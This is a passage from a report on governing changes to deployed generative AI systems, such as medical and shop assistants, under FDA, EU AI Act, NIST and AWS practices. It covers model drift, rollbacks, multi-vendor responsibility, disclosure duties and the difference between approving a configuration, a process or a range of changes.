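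Both tests also assume that the maker knows about the change. If the maker uses an alias, the provider can replace the model without the maker noticing, and nobody will ask whether the modification was substantial. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's quality rules require verification after release when a maker changes the design, but that generative AI can drift without a design change. The FDA has asked makers how they would detect a developer's updates. A maker could start by using a dated version and running the kind of regular comparison that Gao and colleagues devised, though neither would catch every change.

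These plans should also cover rollbacks. If the new model causes trouble while the old one is still available, returning to the complete configuration that was assessed should be easy to justify. It is harder to justify running the old model with a newer prompt and filter, because that combination may never have been assessed. The maker could list the combinations it might need in an emergency and test them in advance.

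### Who signs when several companies own the parts?

Suppose one company runs the aftercare assistant's model, a medical publisher maintains its index, and a software firm owns the booking tool. Each can vouch only for its own part, because only the assistant's maker tests the whole system. The law assigns responsibility similarly. The FDA would hold the maker responsible for the finished device, and the EU would hold the provider of the high-risk system responsible.

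That company may change. If a hospital substantially modifies the assistant, for instance by adding a feature that decides when patients can go home, the hospital becomes the provider under the AI Act and needs a new assessment. The original provider must then supply information and reasonable technical access. But CERRE finds no direct duty for the hospital to tell the original provider about the change, and the Act has few rules on how companies should notify one another.

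It is harder to say who should sign when several separately approved systems feed into one another. CERRE describes a hospital with four such systems, each from a different vendor. One estimates the risk of surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer data, as its approved plan allows. If fewer older patients now count as high-risk, the ward system becomes slower to raise the alarm for them, though nobody has changed it. As in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, an improvement to an upstream system makes a downstream one worse.

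Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. The first vendor followed its plan, the ward system's vendor changed nothing, and the hospital may not know that the two systems are coupled. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible. The hospital is best placed to test the systems together, but it can do so only if the vendors tell it what has changed.

Whoever signs would need at least this much from the other companies:

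| Company | What it would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Exact version, notice of changes to the model and the software that serves it, retirement date |
| Index owner | Build number, embedding model, documents added or removed |
| Tool owner | Interface version, tool description, default settings, planned changes |
| Vendor of a connected system | Any change in the range or meaning of its outputs |

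The model provider's row is the hardest to fill. The AI Act requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give. A provider that states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to help a company that does so anyway. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a provider has to help when its system becomes a component of somebody else's high-risk product.

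The FDA is considering letting a model's developer voluntarily give it a confidential master file. Hall Render reports that the file might cover the model's architecture, training data, known failures, safety guardrails and commitments about updates. Submitting the file would not mean the model was approved for any medical use. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. The FDA's reviewers might then know more about the model than the company that has to vouch for the device. That could improve the review, but it would not alert the maker to changes in the model.

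Someone within each company also has to sign off on a state as good, and this should probably not be only the person who made the change. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI decided that testers' doubts could block a launch. At Anthropic, a harmful line in a prompt had passed several weeks of testing, so a prompt should get a second opinion even when it scores well.

### Configuration, process or range

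The four sets of rules approve different things:

| | What gets approved | Who decides | What a new hosted model requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A configuration | The team | Evaluation, a staged release, then a decision on whether it becomes the baseline |
| NIST | A configuration, and a process for changing it | The organisation | Review and approval before the change |
| EU AI Act | A system for a stated purpose, including foreseen changes | The provider, sometimes with an independent body | A new assessment if the change was unforeseen and affects compliance |
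| FDA plan | A device and a range of later changes, each with a test | The FDA | No new application if the plan covers it and it passes |

Approving a configuration lets staff tell most clearly whether a running system is the approved one, because they can compare it with the manifest. But the approval goes out of date with every release, and a busy approver may start to approve new combinations without reviewing them carefully.

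An approved process can cover any number of releases, but it offers less assurance about any one of them. A control board can follow every step and still approve a prompt that makes the assistant refund year-old kettles, if no member thought to test for that.

A range of permitted changes with pass marks probably works best for components that change often. It also makes people decide what counts as good before they see the results, when they have less reason to bend the limits. But somebody has to think of the right limits. If the aftercare assistant's maker had set a limit only on missed urgent messages, the new model would have passed, with half as many misses but 143 more false alarms a day for nurses.

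The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That might suit generative AI, since no test covers everything patients might write. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade would also depend on the maker finding the failures, and a patient whose urgent message the assistant missed may never know that software read it.

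The shop doesn't need permission to change its assistant, but it could use the same idea. A one-page plan might let the staff replace the hosted model without a meeting if 3,000 test refunds produce no payment to the wrong person and accuracy on gift vouchers stays above 95%. Any change outside those limits would go to a named manager. The plan should also name a deputy, because the provider may retire the model while the manager is on holiday.
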